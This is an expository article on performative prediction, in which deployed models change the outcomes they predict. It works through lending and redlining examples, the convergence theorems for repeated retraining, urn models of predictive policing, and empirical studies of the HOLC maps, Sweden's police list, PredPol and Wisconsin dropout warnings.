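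A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how wrong the model is about a case z. The example uses the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, while a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A lender can check stability by deploying a model, collecting the results and seeing whether any other model fits them better. Checking optimality is harder, because the lender would have to compare models, each on data that only its own deployment would produce.

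In the example, the stable model predicts 10 percent and has an average loss of 0.09. The performative risk is 0.05 + 0.4θ, so the optimal model predicts no defaults and has a loss of 0.05. Its prediction is wrong, since 5 percent of borrowers still default, but the low price prevents half the defaults that occur under the stable model.

A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways for a model to reduce its loss. It can fit the present data better, which the survey calls learning, or it can change the data to make them easier to predict, which it calls steering. On the data that the 10 percent model produces, predicting zero would raise the loss from 0.09 to 0.10, so retraining never produces that prediction. Predicting zero gives a lower loss only after the lender has deployed it and defaults have fallen.

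Steering can also hurt borrowers. With the stronger feedback of 0.9, a lender has a loss of 0.05 if it predicts no defaults, and the same loss if it predicts that everyone will default and charges so much that 95 percent do. Retraining settles on a prediction halfway between these two, with a loss of 0.25, the highest of any prediction. Low prediction error is therefore a poor measure of whether a lender treats an area well. It doesn't measure profit either, since a lender that priced its loans for no defaults might lose money.

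Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within a distance 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. The next part explains ε and γ. In the original example, this bound is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.1. A bound of 0.5 is a weak guarantee for a default rate, which must lie between 0 and 1.

It is not obvious that a stable prediction should exist. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would defeat themselves by changing what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1. On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the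 square to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

If outcomes change abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold, there may be no stable point at which retraining leaves the model unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is certain if the prediction is below one half and impossible otherwise. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A hospital that sends extra staff to every patient above some predicted risk could produce a milder version of this alternation.

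### Why repeated retraining converges

In their main theorem, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point when three numbers satisfy certain conditions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | The most the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit | 0.5 |
| β | The most the slope of the loss can change when a case changes by one unit | 2 |
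| γ | The least by which the slope of the loss rises for each unit of distance from its minimum | 2 |

The slope here is the rate at which the loss changes as θ changes. For the squared error it is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2. The earth mover's distance measures the movement of the data as the smallest amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. Lowering the default rate from 20 to 15 percent means shifting 5 percent of borrowers from default to repayment, a distance of 0.05.

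If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges, and after k rounds the model θₖ satisfies

‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

where θ₀ is the first model, θ_PS is the stable one and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two models. In the example, εβ/γ is 0.5, which is why the distance halves every time.

The theorem follows from comparing two lenders whose models are a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of their average losses at any given model differ by at most βεr. The first lender's retrained model minimises that lender's average loss, so the first lender's slope there is zero and the second lender's is at most βεr. The second lender's slope grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from its own minimum, which is its retrained model. The two retrained models are therefore at most βεr/γ apart.

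One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the distance towards zero, so both lenders end up with the same model. By the same argument, a single lender's model changes less with each round until it settles.

All three conditions are needed in general. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero, and the retrained model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weak the feedback is. The loss of a neural network is usually not convex, so the theorem does not cover most large modern models. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. With a finite sample, the corresponding result requires εβ/γ to be below one half and guarantees only that the model ends up close to the stable one.

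When the feedback is stronger than the theorem allows, the first prediction can determine where later predictions end up. In *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021) study a case in which the probability of an event follows an S-shaped curve as the prediction rises. Predictions of 0 and 1 both come true. With their curve, a lender that started from a prediction of 0.20 would predict 0.17, 0.11 and 0.02 in later rounds, moving toward 0. One that started from 0.25 would predict 0.28, 0.33, 0.45 and 0.65, moving toward 1. The first prediction has a permanent effect even though the lender sees every outcome.

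### A lender that refuses and learns nothing

Suppose the lender in the first example, where the default rate is 0.05 + 0.5θ, refuses every applicant from an area where its prediction exceeds 15 percent. An area with an initial prediction of 30 percent gets no loans. Because the lender has no new data about the area, it keeps its old prediction and refuses again the next year. An identical area with an initial prediction of 12 percent gets loans, and its predicted rate falls to 11 percent, then 10.5, and tends to 10.

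| | Every area gets loans | The lender refuses above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Area that starts at 30% | Tends to 10% | Stays at 30% |
| Identical area that starts at 12% | Tends to 10% | Tends to 10% |

Only the second version is lock-in, because the early prediction causes the refusal, and the refusal prevents the data that would correct the prediction. The 30 percent forecast was inaccurate even at the loan price it implied, since only 20 percent of borrowers would have defaulted. One round of loans would not be enough to end the refusals in the area, because 20 percent is still above the cut-off. A second round would bring the prediction down to 15 percent.

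The strength of the feedback is the same in both versions, so εβ/γ is still 0.5. The convergence theorem assumes that the lender sees the full distribution D(θ) after deploying a model. It doesn't apply to the second version because, with selective labels, the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepted.

The example assumes that the lender treats areas separately and learns about each only from its own loans there. Repayment data from other lenders would break the lock-in. A model that learned from similar areas might also break it, if the lender had lent in any.

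### Limiting the damage from missing outcomes

The first section described a lender that kept refusing nine in ten applicants, all of whom would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues use that example to prove that retraining on accepted cases can end with a model as far from the right one as the permitted range allows. That range can be any size, so the error has no general limit.

Their solution requires the lender to know something about the people it refused. Let α(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x would repay. The lender may not know α(x), but suppose it knows that α(x) lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. With y now equal to 1 for repayment, the expected loss for this applicant is

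ℓ(x, 0; θ) + α(x)Δ

where Δ is the loss if the applicant repays minus the loss if the applicant defaults. This is a straight line in α(x), so its highest value must be at l or u. Valdrighi and colleagues replace the unknown loss with a smooth formula that is always above both ends:

ℓ(x, 0; θ) + log(exp(lΔ) + exp(uΔ))

The lender uses this worst-case loss for refused applicants and the ordinary loss for accepted ones, then retrains as usual. Valdrighi and colleagues call the procedure robust repeated risk minimization.

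The limits on a refused applicant's probability of repayment come from similar applicants whose loans the lender approved. Suppose this probability can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If accepted applicants of a certain kind repay 80 percent of the time, a refused applicant one unit away must have a probability between 65 and 95 percent. Accepting a new kind of applicant can narrow the limits for others, and earlier acceptances remain useful.

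Let κ be the largest difference that one round of this procedure can make, compared with retraining on everyone's true outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show that κ is small when the lender refuses few people or has narrow limits for those it refuses. In the long run, the distance from the true stable model is at most

κ / (1 − εβ/γ)

The final error can be up to twice κ with the first example's feedback, and up to ten times κ with the stronger feedback of 0.9. Stronger feedback makes missing data more harmful because each round's error affects the next round's data.

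They tested the method in a simulated loan market based on American credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, a model assessed 100,000 applicants and approved those it gave at least a 50% chance of repaying. Scores then rose for people who were likely to repay and fell for the others. The higher the chance of repayment the model had predicted for someone, the more their score changed.

The robust method came closer than the other methods to the model a lender would reach if it had everyone's outcomes. By the end, the limits for refused applicants were only about 8 percentage points apart on average. A method that also used data from earlier rounds did hardly any better than plain retraining on accepted applicants, because more records of the same kind of borrower did not make up for the missing ones.

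The main difficulty is that the simulation supplied the figure of 0.15 per unit of distance. A real lender cannot find this figure from its accepted applicants alone, because the probability might change faster among the people it refuses. Errors in the figure had a fairly small effect on the results. When the researchers set it 50 percent too high, the distance from the stable model rose from 0.21 to 0.28. When they set it 50 percent too low, the distance fell to 0.16, but the limits were no longer guaranteed to contain the true value. In an appendix, the researchers estimate the figure from a small group of applicants accepted at random, which is a form of exploration.

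The method would help less in a city where lenders had redlined every neighbourhood of a certain kind. The nearest accepted borrowers might then be very different from the refused ones, and the limits might be too wide to be of much use to the lender.

### Police records and early luck

A decision can also affect how much data the institution collects about each place without stopping collection anywhere. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory, to model software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime.

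A simple model has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball from an urn, visits A if it is red or B if it is black, and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the crime records, so an area with more recorded crime gets more visits, which produce more records.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. Each should then get half the visits, but the urn's long-run share of red balls is random. It follows a beta distribution that depends only on the numbers of balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. With three red balls and one black, area A gets 75 percent of the visits on average, however long the process runs, although the areas are identical. Later discoveries tend to match whatever split has emerged, so they lock in both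 the early record and early luck.

If crime rates differ even slightly, for example 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the urn eventually sends every officer to B, whatever the starting numbers. The loop no longer preserves the old record, but it allocates officers far out of proportion to the difference in crime.

But "eventually" can be an extremely long time. Ignoring chance, A's records grow in proportion to B's raised to the power 10/11. If A and B started with equal records, the split would reach 40:60 after B's records had grown about 86-fold, and 10:90 after they had grown about 31 billion-fold. Over any realistic period, the early records and luck would matter more than the difference in crime.

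Ensign and colleagues simulated police deployment with an urn in which each ball represents a recorded incident and has a 1 percent chance of being removed in every round. They used data from Oakland, California, with 609 past drug incidents in one district and 379 in another. Estimates of actual drug use implied that 56.7 percent of police should go to the first district, but in simulations of 1,000 days, the share sent there moved towards 100 percent.

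The simulations also included crimes that residents report, which enter the records regardless of where police are sent. When these counted as much as crimes officers discovered, the urn still settled on the wrong split, but the error was much smaller. The researchers' formula gives about 60 percent for the first district instead of 56.7. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in every area, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. Repayment data from other lenders could similarly reduce the error in a credit market.

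They also corrected the urn by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If the police visit A on 90 percent of days, the software should ignore 90 percent of the crimes they find there, and only 10 percent of those they find in B. This removes the advantage A gets from extra visits. The correction works because the police sometimes visit both areas, so it can't help a lender that never lends in an area and therefore has no records there to adjust.

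### Increasing returns

Ensign and colleagues took their urn models from mathematics and computer science, but a similar argument was already well known in economics. In the 1980s, Brian Arthur used it to explain how a market could settle on one of two competing technologies. Some buyers naturally prefer the first technology and some the second, but each sale makes a technology more useful to the next buyer, for example because more people can repair it. Economists call this effect increasing returns. If one technology gets far enough ahead by luck, even buyers who naturally prefer the other will choose it.

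Arthur also studied a more general urn model with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, in which the chance of adding each colour can depend in any way on the current mixture. Early events can have a permanent effect if the curve describing that relationship has several resting points, because the urn can then settle at different mixtures. With only one resting point, it settles at the same mixture every time. Dong and colleagues' S-shaped curve works in much the same way.

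In Arthur's market, each sale improves the technology itself, whereas in the simple policing urn and the model of the lender that refuses, the places stay the same and only the records about them change. This difference matters when applying Arthur's idea to redlining, because better information could end the lock-in in these two models but would not be enough to end it in Arthur's.

### What a loan does to the borrower

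Loans also change the people who receive them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this by giving each applicant a credit score that rises after repayment and falls after default. The expected change for an accepted applicant with score x is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where ρ(x) is the probability of repayment, c₊ is the number of points gained by repaying and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default. A group's average score changes by the sum of Δ(x) over everyone in the group who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group.

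Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone whose probability of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, so it lends only to people whose repayment probability is above 80 percent.

| Probability of repayment | Bank's decision | Expected change in score with a loan | Expected change under the bank's policy |
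|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Accepts | +35 | +35 |
| 75% | Refuses | +12.5 | 0 |
| 50% | Refuses | −25 | 0 |

The person in the middle row would probably have benefited from a loan that the bank had good financial reasons to refuse, while the person in the last row would probably have been worse off with one. As a bank lends to more of a group, starting with its safest members, the group's average score therefore rises at first and then falls. So a rule that makes a bank accept two groups at equal rates can harm the group it was supposed to help.

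The model describes only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. The refused applicants in the table therefore fall further behind only because the accepted applicant's score rises. Redlining could do more damage, since a homeowner who cannot borrow may be unable to repair a roof. Liu and colleagues note that a simple change to the model would include such effects.

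In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) model lending in which a refusal can lower an applicant's score, then apply the same lending policy again to the changed population. If repaying a loan makes a borrower more likely to repay the next one, a lender that counts only its gains and losses on actual loans can reduce its later losses by also lending to a few people just below its break-even point.

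The result is more troubling for a lender that judges itself by accuracy, because its accuracy can improve when an applicant's position gets worse. If an applicant has an even chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whatever it decides. If she then defaults on a loan and her chance of repaying another falls to 10 percent, the lender can refuse her next time and be wrong only one time in ten. An institution that reports better predictions after several rounds of retraining may therefore have harmed the people it makes predictions about.

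### Adding memory to the model

The distribution map, D(θ), depends only on the model in use now, so deploying the same model in 1940 and in 1990 must produce the same data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, under this assumption, the population always responds as if the current model were the first.

Such a map can't represent an effect that outlasts a policy. Suppose a lender has for many years priced loans in an area for a 30 percent default risk, and 20 percent of borrowers there default. A new law then forces the lender to charge the same price there as everywhere else, based on a predicted default rate of 10 percent. Under the map, the area's default rate drops to 10 percent immediately, but its residents would still have smaller savings and damaged credit files. Gaps along the HOLC's lines remained measurable for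 decades after Congress outlawed redlining.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace D(θ) with a transition map, in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In one version, called geometric decay, the data move only part of the way towards D(θ) in each round:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

dₜ is the distribution of the data in round t, and δ is the fraction of the distance that the data cover. If δ is 1, the formula reduces to the version without memory.

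Suppose each round lasts one year and δ is 0.1. After the new law, the area's default rate falls from 20 percent to 19, then to 18.1, and the gap is less than half its original size after seven years. Without the law, a lender that retrained every year would also lower its price, but more slowly, because each year's price would reflect the previous year's defaults. The gap would then take 14 years to halve, so feedback can double the time an old effect takes to fade without making it permanent.

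Memory can also make repeated retraining less stable. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits the effect of both the previous data and the model. When β equals γ, as it does for squared error, this condition requires ε to be below 0.5, compared with 1 without memory. In their example, where ε is 0.6, successive changes shrink by 40 percent a round without memory but grow by 20 percent with it.

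Their condition guarantees convergence, but some systems converge without meeting it. In the seven-year example, nine-tenths of the old data carry over each year, so ε is at least 0.9 and the condition fails, yet retraining still converges to 10 percent. A system that fails the condition is therefore not necessarily locked in.

Brown and colleagues also show that if ε is below 1, deploying the same model repeatedly leads to the same data from any starting point. Memory of this kind therefore produces persistence but not lock-in. A temporary difference can still affect people who need a loan while it lasts. In another of their simulations, three groups with identical finances reacted to a lender's new models at different speeds. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest, after which the difference disappeared.

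The later paper *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on every model deployed so far. This is broad enough to include redlining, but an investigator would still have to find out how a particular place responds to the models.

Lock-in can arise when memory combines with refusals. Return to the area that starts with a false prediction of 30 percent and gets no loans because the cut-off is 15 percent. This time, let the lack of credit damage the area. Owners cannot pay for repairs and shops close, so the underlying default rate rises from 5 percent by one percentage point a year, until it reaches 15 percent after ten years. The default rate is now

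0.15 + 0.5θ

and a prediction of 30 percent has become exactly right.

In the first year, two rounds of loans would have produced enough evidence to change the lender's decision. By the tenth year, 30 percent of borrowers in a trial priced for a 30 percent default risk would default, giving the lender good evidence for refusing to lend. Even at the lender's lowest price, 15 percent would default. Ending the lock-in by then would require repairing the damage to the area as well as correcting the lender's records.

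## Measuring self-fulfilling predictions in historical records

Economists' estimates of the effects of the HOLC's redlining map translate fairly directly into the terms of performative prediction. The map corresponds to the model, and its grades are the predictions. Lenders deployed the model whenever they acted on those grades, or on similar ones of their own. The prices and census figures of later decades come from D(θ), the distribution that a deployed model produces. Nobody can observe how the same streets would have changed without a map, so researchers estimate this from cities that the HOLC never mapped, or from lines on the map whose two sides were almost the same in 1930.

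### Foresight and self-fulfilment in the same gap

Aaronson and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the difference in house values between C and D areas from 1950 to 1980 to the maps. If a typical C house was worth $100 more than a typical D house, about $60 of that gap would have existed without the maps. Anyone who tests the maps by comparing their grades with later prices will find the full $100 gap and credit the appraisers with foreseeing all of it, including the $40 that the maps helped to create.

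If G₁ is the gap with the map and G₀ is the gap there would have been without it, then

G₁ = G₀ + (G₁ − G₀)

100 = 60 + 40

Only G₁ appears in the records. An investigator has to estimate G₀, and no test of accuracy can do that.

Even the $60 overstates the agents' foresight, because part of the gap already existed when they inspected the houses. The table splits the $60 using invented figures.

| Part of the later gap | Amount | What the appraisers did |
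|---|---|---|
| Already there when they drew the map | $35 | Observed it |
| Would have appeared later without the map | $25 | Foresaw it |
| Appeared because people acted on the grades | $40 | Helped to cause it |

A test that looked only at the growth in the gap would overstate the map's predictive accuracy even more, since the map itself caused $40 of the $65 growth. The appraisers may also have foreseen nothing. If the gap was $80 in 1930 and would have shrunk to $60 without the map, the neighbourhoods were converging and the map reversed the trend.

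The map's effect on house values inflates the share of variation that the grades explain even more than it inflates the gap between grades. Suppose half the houses are in C areas and half in D areas, and values within each grade have a standard deviation of $100. With a gap of $100, the grade explains 20 percent of the variation in house values. Without the $40 caused by the map, the gap would be $60 and the grade would explain only 8 percent, so more than half of the map's apparent predictive power would come from its own effect on values.

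By the same estimates, the maps account for less of the gap in the Black share of residents, and for less of every gap after 1980. The FHA often avoided the same areas, so the self-fulfilling prediction may have been the FHA's.

### What one deployment leaves unknown

Researchers have one deployment of the HOLC's map, places to compare it with, and seven decades of later outcomes. They can use this record to show that a prediction changed an outcome, but they would need outcomes under several different maps to trace D(θ), the distribution of outcomes as a function of the map used.

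The actual gap was $100, but the appraisers never wrote down how large a gap they expected. Assuming the gap changed linearly with their forecast, it was 60 + 0.4 × the forecast if they expected $100, or 60 + 0.8 × the forecast if they expected $50. Both formulas fit the record exactly. But if lenders had kept revising the forecast to match the latest prices, the gap would have stayed at $100 under the first formula and climbed towards $300 under the second.

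Nobody redrew the HOLC maps using the results of earlier ones. Baltimore had two, but they were made about seven months apart, too close together for the second to reflect the effects of the first. Researchers can estimate the effect of being in a D-graded area, but without a clear record of how many lenders acted on the grade, they can't calculate what would have happened if all of them had.

Some of this evidence may still exist outside the HOLC's files:

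- **Successive FHA maps.** Two maps of one city, some years apart, would let researchers compare areas whose rating changed with similar areas whose rating did not. Most of these maps are gone, but the FHA's 1953 analysis of Baltimore shows that it was still revising its assessments.
- **Revised appraisal manuals.** A new edition that gave more weight to race or the age of houses would have lowered some neighbourhoods' ratings on a known date. Researchers could apply both editions to the same census data to work out which ones.
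- **Insurance claims.** If FHA officials cited past defaults when they changed a rating, that would be evidence of retraining.
- **Lenders' loan files.** A file that quotes a rating shows that somebody used it, and county land records can date the loan.

### When past predictions reveal their own effect

Modern institutions can store every prediction they make, which seems to solve the problem. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that it often doesn't. They consider cases with features x, a prediction ŷ based on those features, and an outcome y that may depend on both. The aim is to learn

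M(x, ŷ) = E[y | x, do(ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for cases with features x if somebody sets their prediction to ŷ.

Self-fulfilling predictions are hard to measure in historical records because most models always give the same prediction for the same features. Let x be a measure of a borrower's debts, and suppose that a lender always predicts a loss of ŷ = 2x and that the actual loss, y, averages 3x. The debts may cause all of the loss, so that y = 3x whatever the lender predicts, or the prediction may cause some of it, so that y = x + ŷ. Both explanations fit the old data equally well. If the lender switches to a model that predicts ŷ = x, losses will stay at 3x under the first explanation and fall to 2x under the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of data from the old model is enough to tell which explanation is correct.

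They also simulated the problem with 200,000 records based on American census data. When the predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, a model that used them as an extra input did worse than one that ignored them when tested under a new set of predictions. But ignoring the predictions also causes errors. If each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the outcome, and a new model's predictions differ from the old ones by 20 points, forecasts based on the old data will be wrong by 10 points.

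Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which past data do reveal the effect:

- **Random variation.** If the lender adds a random amount to each prediction, borrowers with the same features get different predictions. Any systematic difference in their outcomes must then come from the predictions. A small amount of noise was enough in the simulations. Some institutions add such noise to protect privacy, but regulation prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random.
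- **Cut-offs.** If a lender classes applicants as high or low risk at a score of 600, a jump in outcomes there reveals the effect of the classification, as in a regression discontinuity design. Without stronger assumptions, it reveals this only for people close to the cut-off.
- **A model more complex than the world.** If debts affect losses in a straight line but the predictions follow a curve, any curve in the losses must come from the predictions. This requires no experiment, but somebody has to know that the direct effect really is a straight line.

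A random forest could reproduce most of the HOLC's grades from census data, so similar streets in mapped cities usually had the same grade, which leaves little to compare. Unmapped cities help because they contain similar streets with no grade. A boundary between grades comes close to the cut-off the method needs only if the areas on either side were almost the same before grading. The assumption about complexity is harder to justify, since nobody knows whether poverty affects house prices linearly.

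Redlining also breaks two of the method's assumptions. The first is that the prediction for one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. A buyer who can't borrow on one side of a line may buy on the other, so changing one area's grade has a different effect from introducing a map of the whole city. Comparisons across a line are closer to measuring the effect of changing one grade, while comparisons between cities are closer to measuring the effect of the whole map, which is one reason to expect their estimates to differ.

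The other assumption is that predictions do not change the features. The grades changed who lived in an area, so its population in 1950 was partly a result of its grade. An investigator who adjusts for the 1950 population will remove some of the effect they are trying to measure, so they should adjust for features from before the map instead.

### Outside change and inherited error

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to any prediction, such as a recession or a new law. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent the data in round t as a mixture:

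Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that changes for reasons unrelated to the model, and αₜ is its share of the data. If αₜ is 0, the formula reduces to ordinary performative prediction. If αₜ is 1, the model has no influence on the data.

Outside data weaken the loop. If αₜ is the share of data that comes from outside, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. The original convergence theorem requires εβ/γ to be below 1, but if it is 1.5 and half the data come from outside, the distance still shrinks by at least a quarter per round. However, the stable model changes with Pₜ, so a lender may be retraining toward a model that keeps changing.

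Lee and Zrnic's results assume that αₜ is known, but a historian would have to estimate it. The 60:40 split of the house-value gap is not enough to do this, because the same $40 could come from a strong response in a small part of the market or a weak response in all of it.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for self-fulfilling predictions directly by giving different predictions to different groups and checking whether the groups' outcomes differ by more than chance. They find that this works in many settings, but in others there are too few interventions to distinguish an effect from none. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a lender would need about 680 borrowers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 10 to 15 percent, and about 14,700 in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 11 percent.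 A null result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that predictions have no effect.

Repeated retraining also passes errors from one model to the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) splits a retrained model's error into the sampling error of the current round and the error inherited through data that earlier, imperfect models shaped. A standard margin of error includes only the current round's sampling error.

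Suppose the lender in the earlier example, whose predictions affect defaults, has the same sampling error in every round. After many rounds, a standard 95 percent interval will contain the stable prediction about 91 percent of the time if each point of predicted risk adds 0.5 points to the default rate, but only about 61 percent of the time if each point adds 0.9. Gao and colleagues correct the interval by slightly varying the deployed model to see how the data respond. This method can't be used on a map from 1937, because researchers can no longer vary the map and observe the response.

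An institution may also draw the wrong conclusions from data on the people it already serves. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which predictions come true in the sample but fail in the wider population. They prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

### A public list of troubled neighbourhoods in Sweden

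In December 2015 the Swedish police unexpectedly published an internal list of 55 "troubled neighborhoods", with maps. Newspapers soon called these neighborhoods no-go zones. The list resembles the HOLC's D areas, except that researchers know the exact date it became public.

Domínguez, Grönqvist and Santavirta (2025), in *Effects of Neighborhood Labeling on Student Performance and Sorting*, used a difference-in-differences design to measure the effect of labeling neighborhoods. They compared about 46,000 students finishing compulsory school in labeled areas with about 522,000 in other urban areas, giving more weight to areas that had resembled the labeled ones. They found no change in staffing at nearby police stations or in local schools, so any effect probably came from the label.

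| Outcome | Estimated effect of listing | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Final grades in compulsory school | −0.018 standard deviations | No |
| Eligibility for high school | −1.9 percentage points | No |
| Distance to chosen high school | +6.4% | Yes |
| Quality of chosen high school | −0.043 standard deviations | Only at the 10 percent level |
| Parents without a job | −0.3 percentage points | No |
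| Parents' earnings | +0.3% | No |

Students travelled further to school after the listing, and perhaps to slightly worse schools, though the drop in school quality was not statistically significant in two other versions of the analysis. The estimated drop was largest among students from the most advantaged families, at 0.128 standard deviations. Domínguez and colleagues also cite a separate estimate that listing lowered house prices by 3.7 percent.

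These effects of a label do not by themselves establish a feedback loop. The police chose areas partly for their unemployment and poverty, so if listing an area made these worse, the area would be more likely to be listed again. The null result for parents is fairly informative, because the standard errors are small enough to rule out a fall in earnings of more than about 2 percent or a rise in joblessness of more than about 0.3 percentage points.

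It doesn't rule out every feedback loop, because local officers' views on organised crime and residents' trust also counted, and a published label could influence an officer's next assessment. By 2019 the police had removed only three areas from the list. But the listed areas had been persistently poor before the list was published, so the fact that they stayed on it isn't evidence that being listed kept them there.

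### Predictive policing in simulation and in practice

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a crime-prediction algorithm on records of drug crimes in Oakland. The algorithm had been published by researchers at PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. As Isaac (2018) recounts in *Human in the Loop*, health surveys implied that drug use was spread across the city, but police had recorded most drug crime in two largely non-white, low-income districts. The algorithm would have sent police back to those districts, and Black residents would have been about twice as likely as white residents to be in a targeted area.

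Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop by assuming a 20 percent chance that patrols would discover additional crimes in the targeted squares. The algorithm's predictions placed crime in those squares with steadily increasing confidence. Like the urn model that Ensign and colleagues built, this simulation shows what happens if patrols add to the records that guide later patrols, but it doesn't measure how much they add.

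The Markup (2021), a news outlet, pointed out that the study involved no predictions that police had used. Critics also questioned the choice of drug crime. Isaac replied that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the crimes the company could predict.

A randomized trial in Los Angeles came closer to the real use of such software. Three police divisions took part between November 2011 and January 2013, for 124 to 234 test days each. On each test day, a division's officers received a map with 20 small target areas. The day was randomly assigned to use areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70).

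Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but more crime occurred there too. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions. In the third, they were lower with the algorithm, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent with the analysts.

The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more biased than the analysts did. It can't show that either was unbiased, because every day had a map. It is also a poor test for a feedback loop. The algorithm learned from crimes reported on all days, so if patrols distorted the records, the distortion would have affected both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. And the algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, mostly from the public, so extra arrests did not feed directly into its next map. Using arrests or drug crimes as inputs could have produced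 a different result.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023) uses better variation, from an American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 its police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose target areas. PredPol kept calculating the old map in the background but no longer sent it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare the areas officers were told to patrol with those the old map would have selected. The HOLC's maps lack this kind of record, which contains two versions of a prediction and shows which one people saw.

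Patrols prompted by the map reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Jabri also found weaker evidence that the patrols increased recorded traffic incidents. Racial disparities in arrests grew, partly because arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell.

Whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself therefore depends on which crimes the software learns from. If patrols prevent robberies, the next map will show less risk in the places they visited, and the loop corrects itself. If the software also learned from traffic offences, which it did not in this jurisdiction, patrols would find more of them and the loop would reinforce itself. A self-correcting loop can still misjudge an area's underlying risk, and it does nothing to prevent unequal arrests.

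### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

When a school receives a warning about a student, it is supposed to prevent the predicted outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues use these warning systems as an example of cases where institutions want their predictions to change what happens.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which began in 2012, estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and sorted students into risk categories. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied over 200,000 students, comparing those whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk category. The high-risk label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 2 percent to a rise of 12 percent.

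The warnings may therefore have had no effect, but if they had one, it probably made the predictions look less accurate, the reverse of the HOLC's case. About 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of high-risk students, a gap of 27 points. If the warnings raised the high-risk group's graduation rate by 5 points and didn't affect the other students, the gap would have been 32 points without them. A test of accuracy would then understate the system's ability to predict.

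Earlier randomized trials of warning systems also found little effect. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

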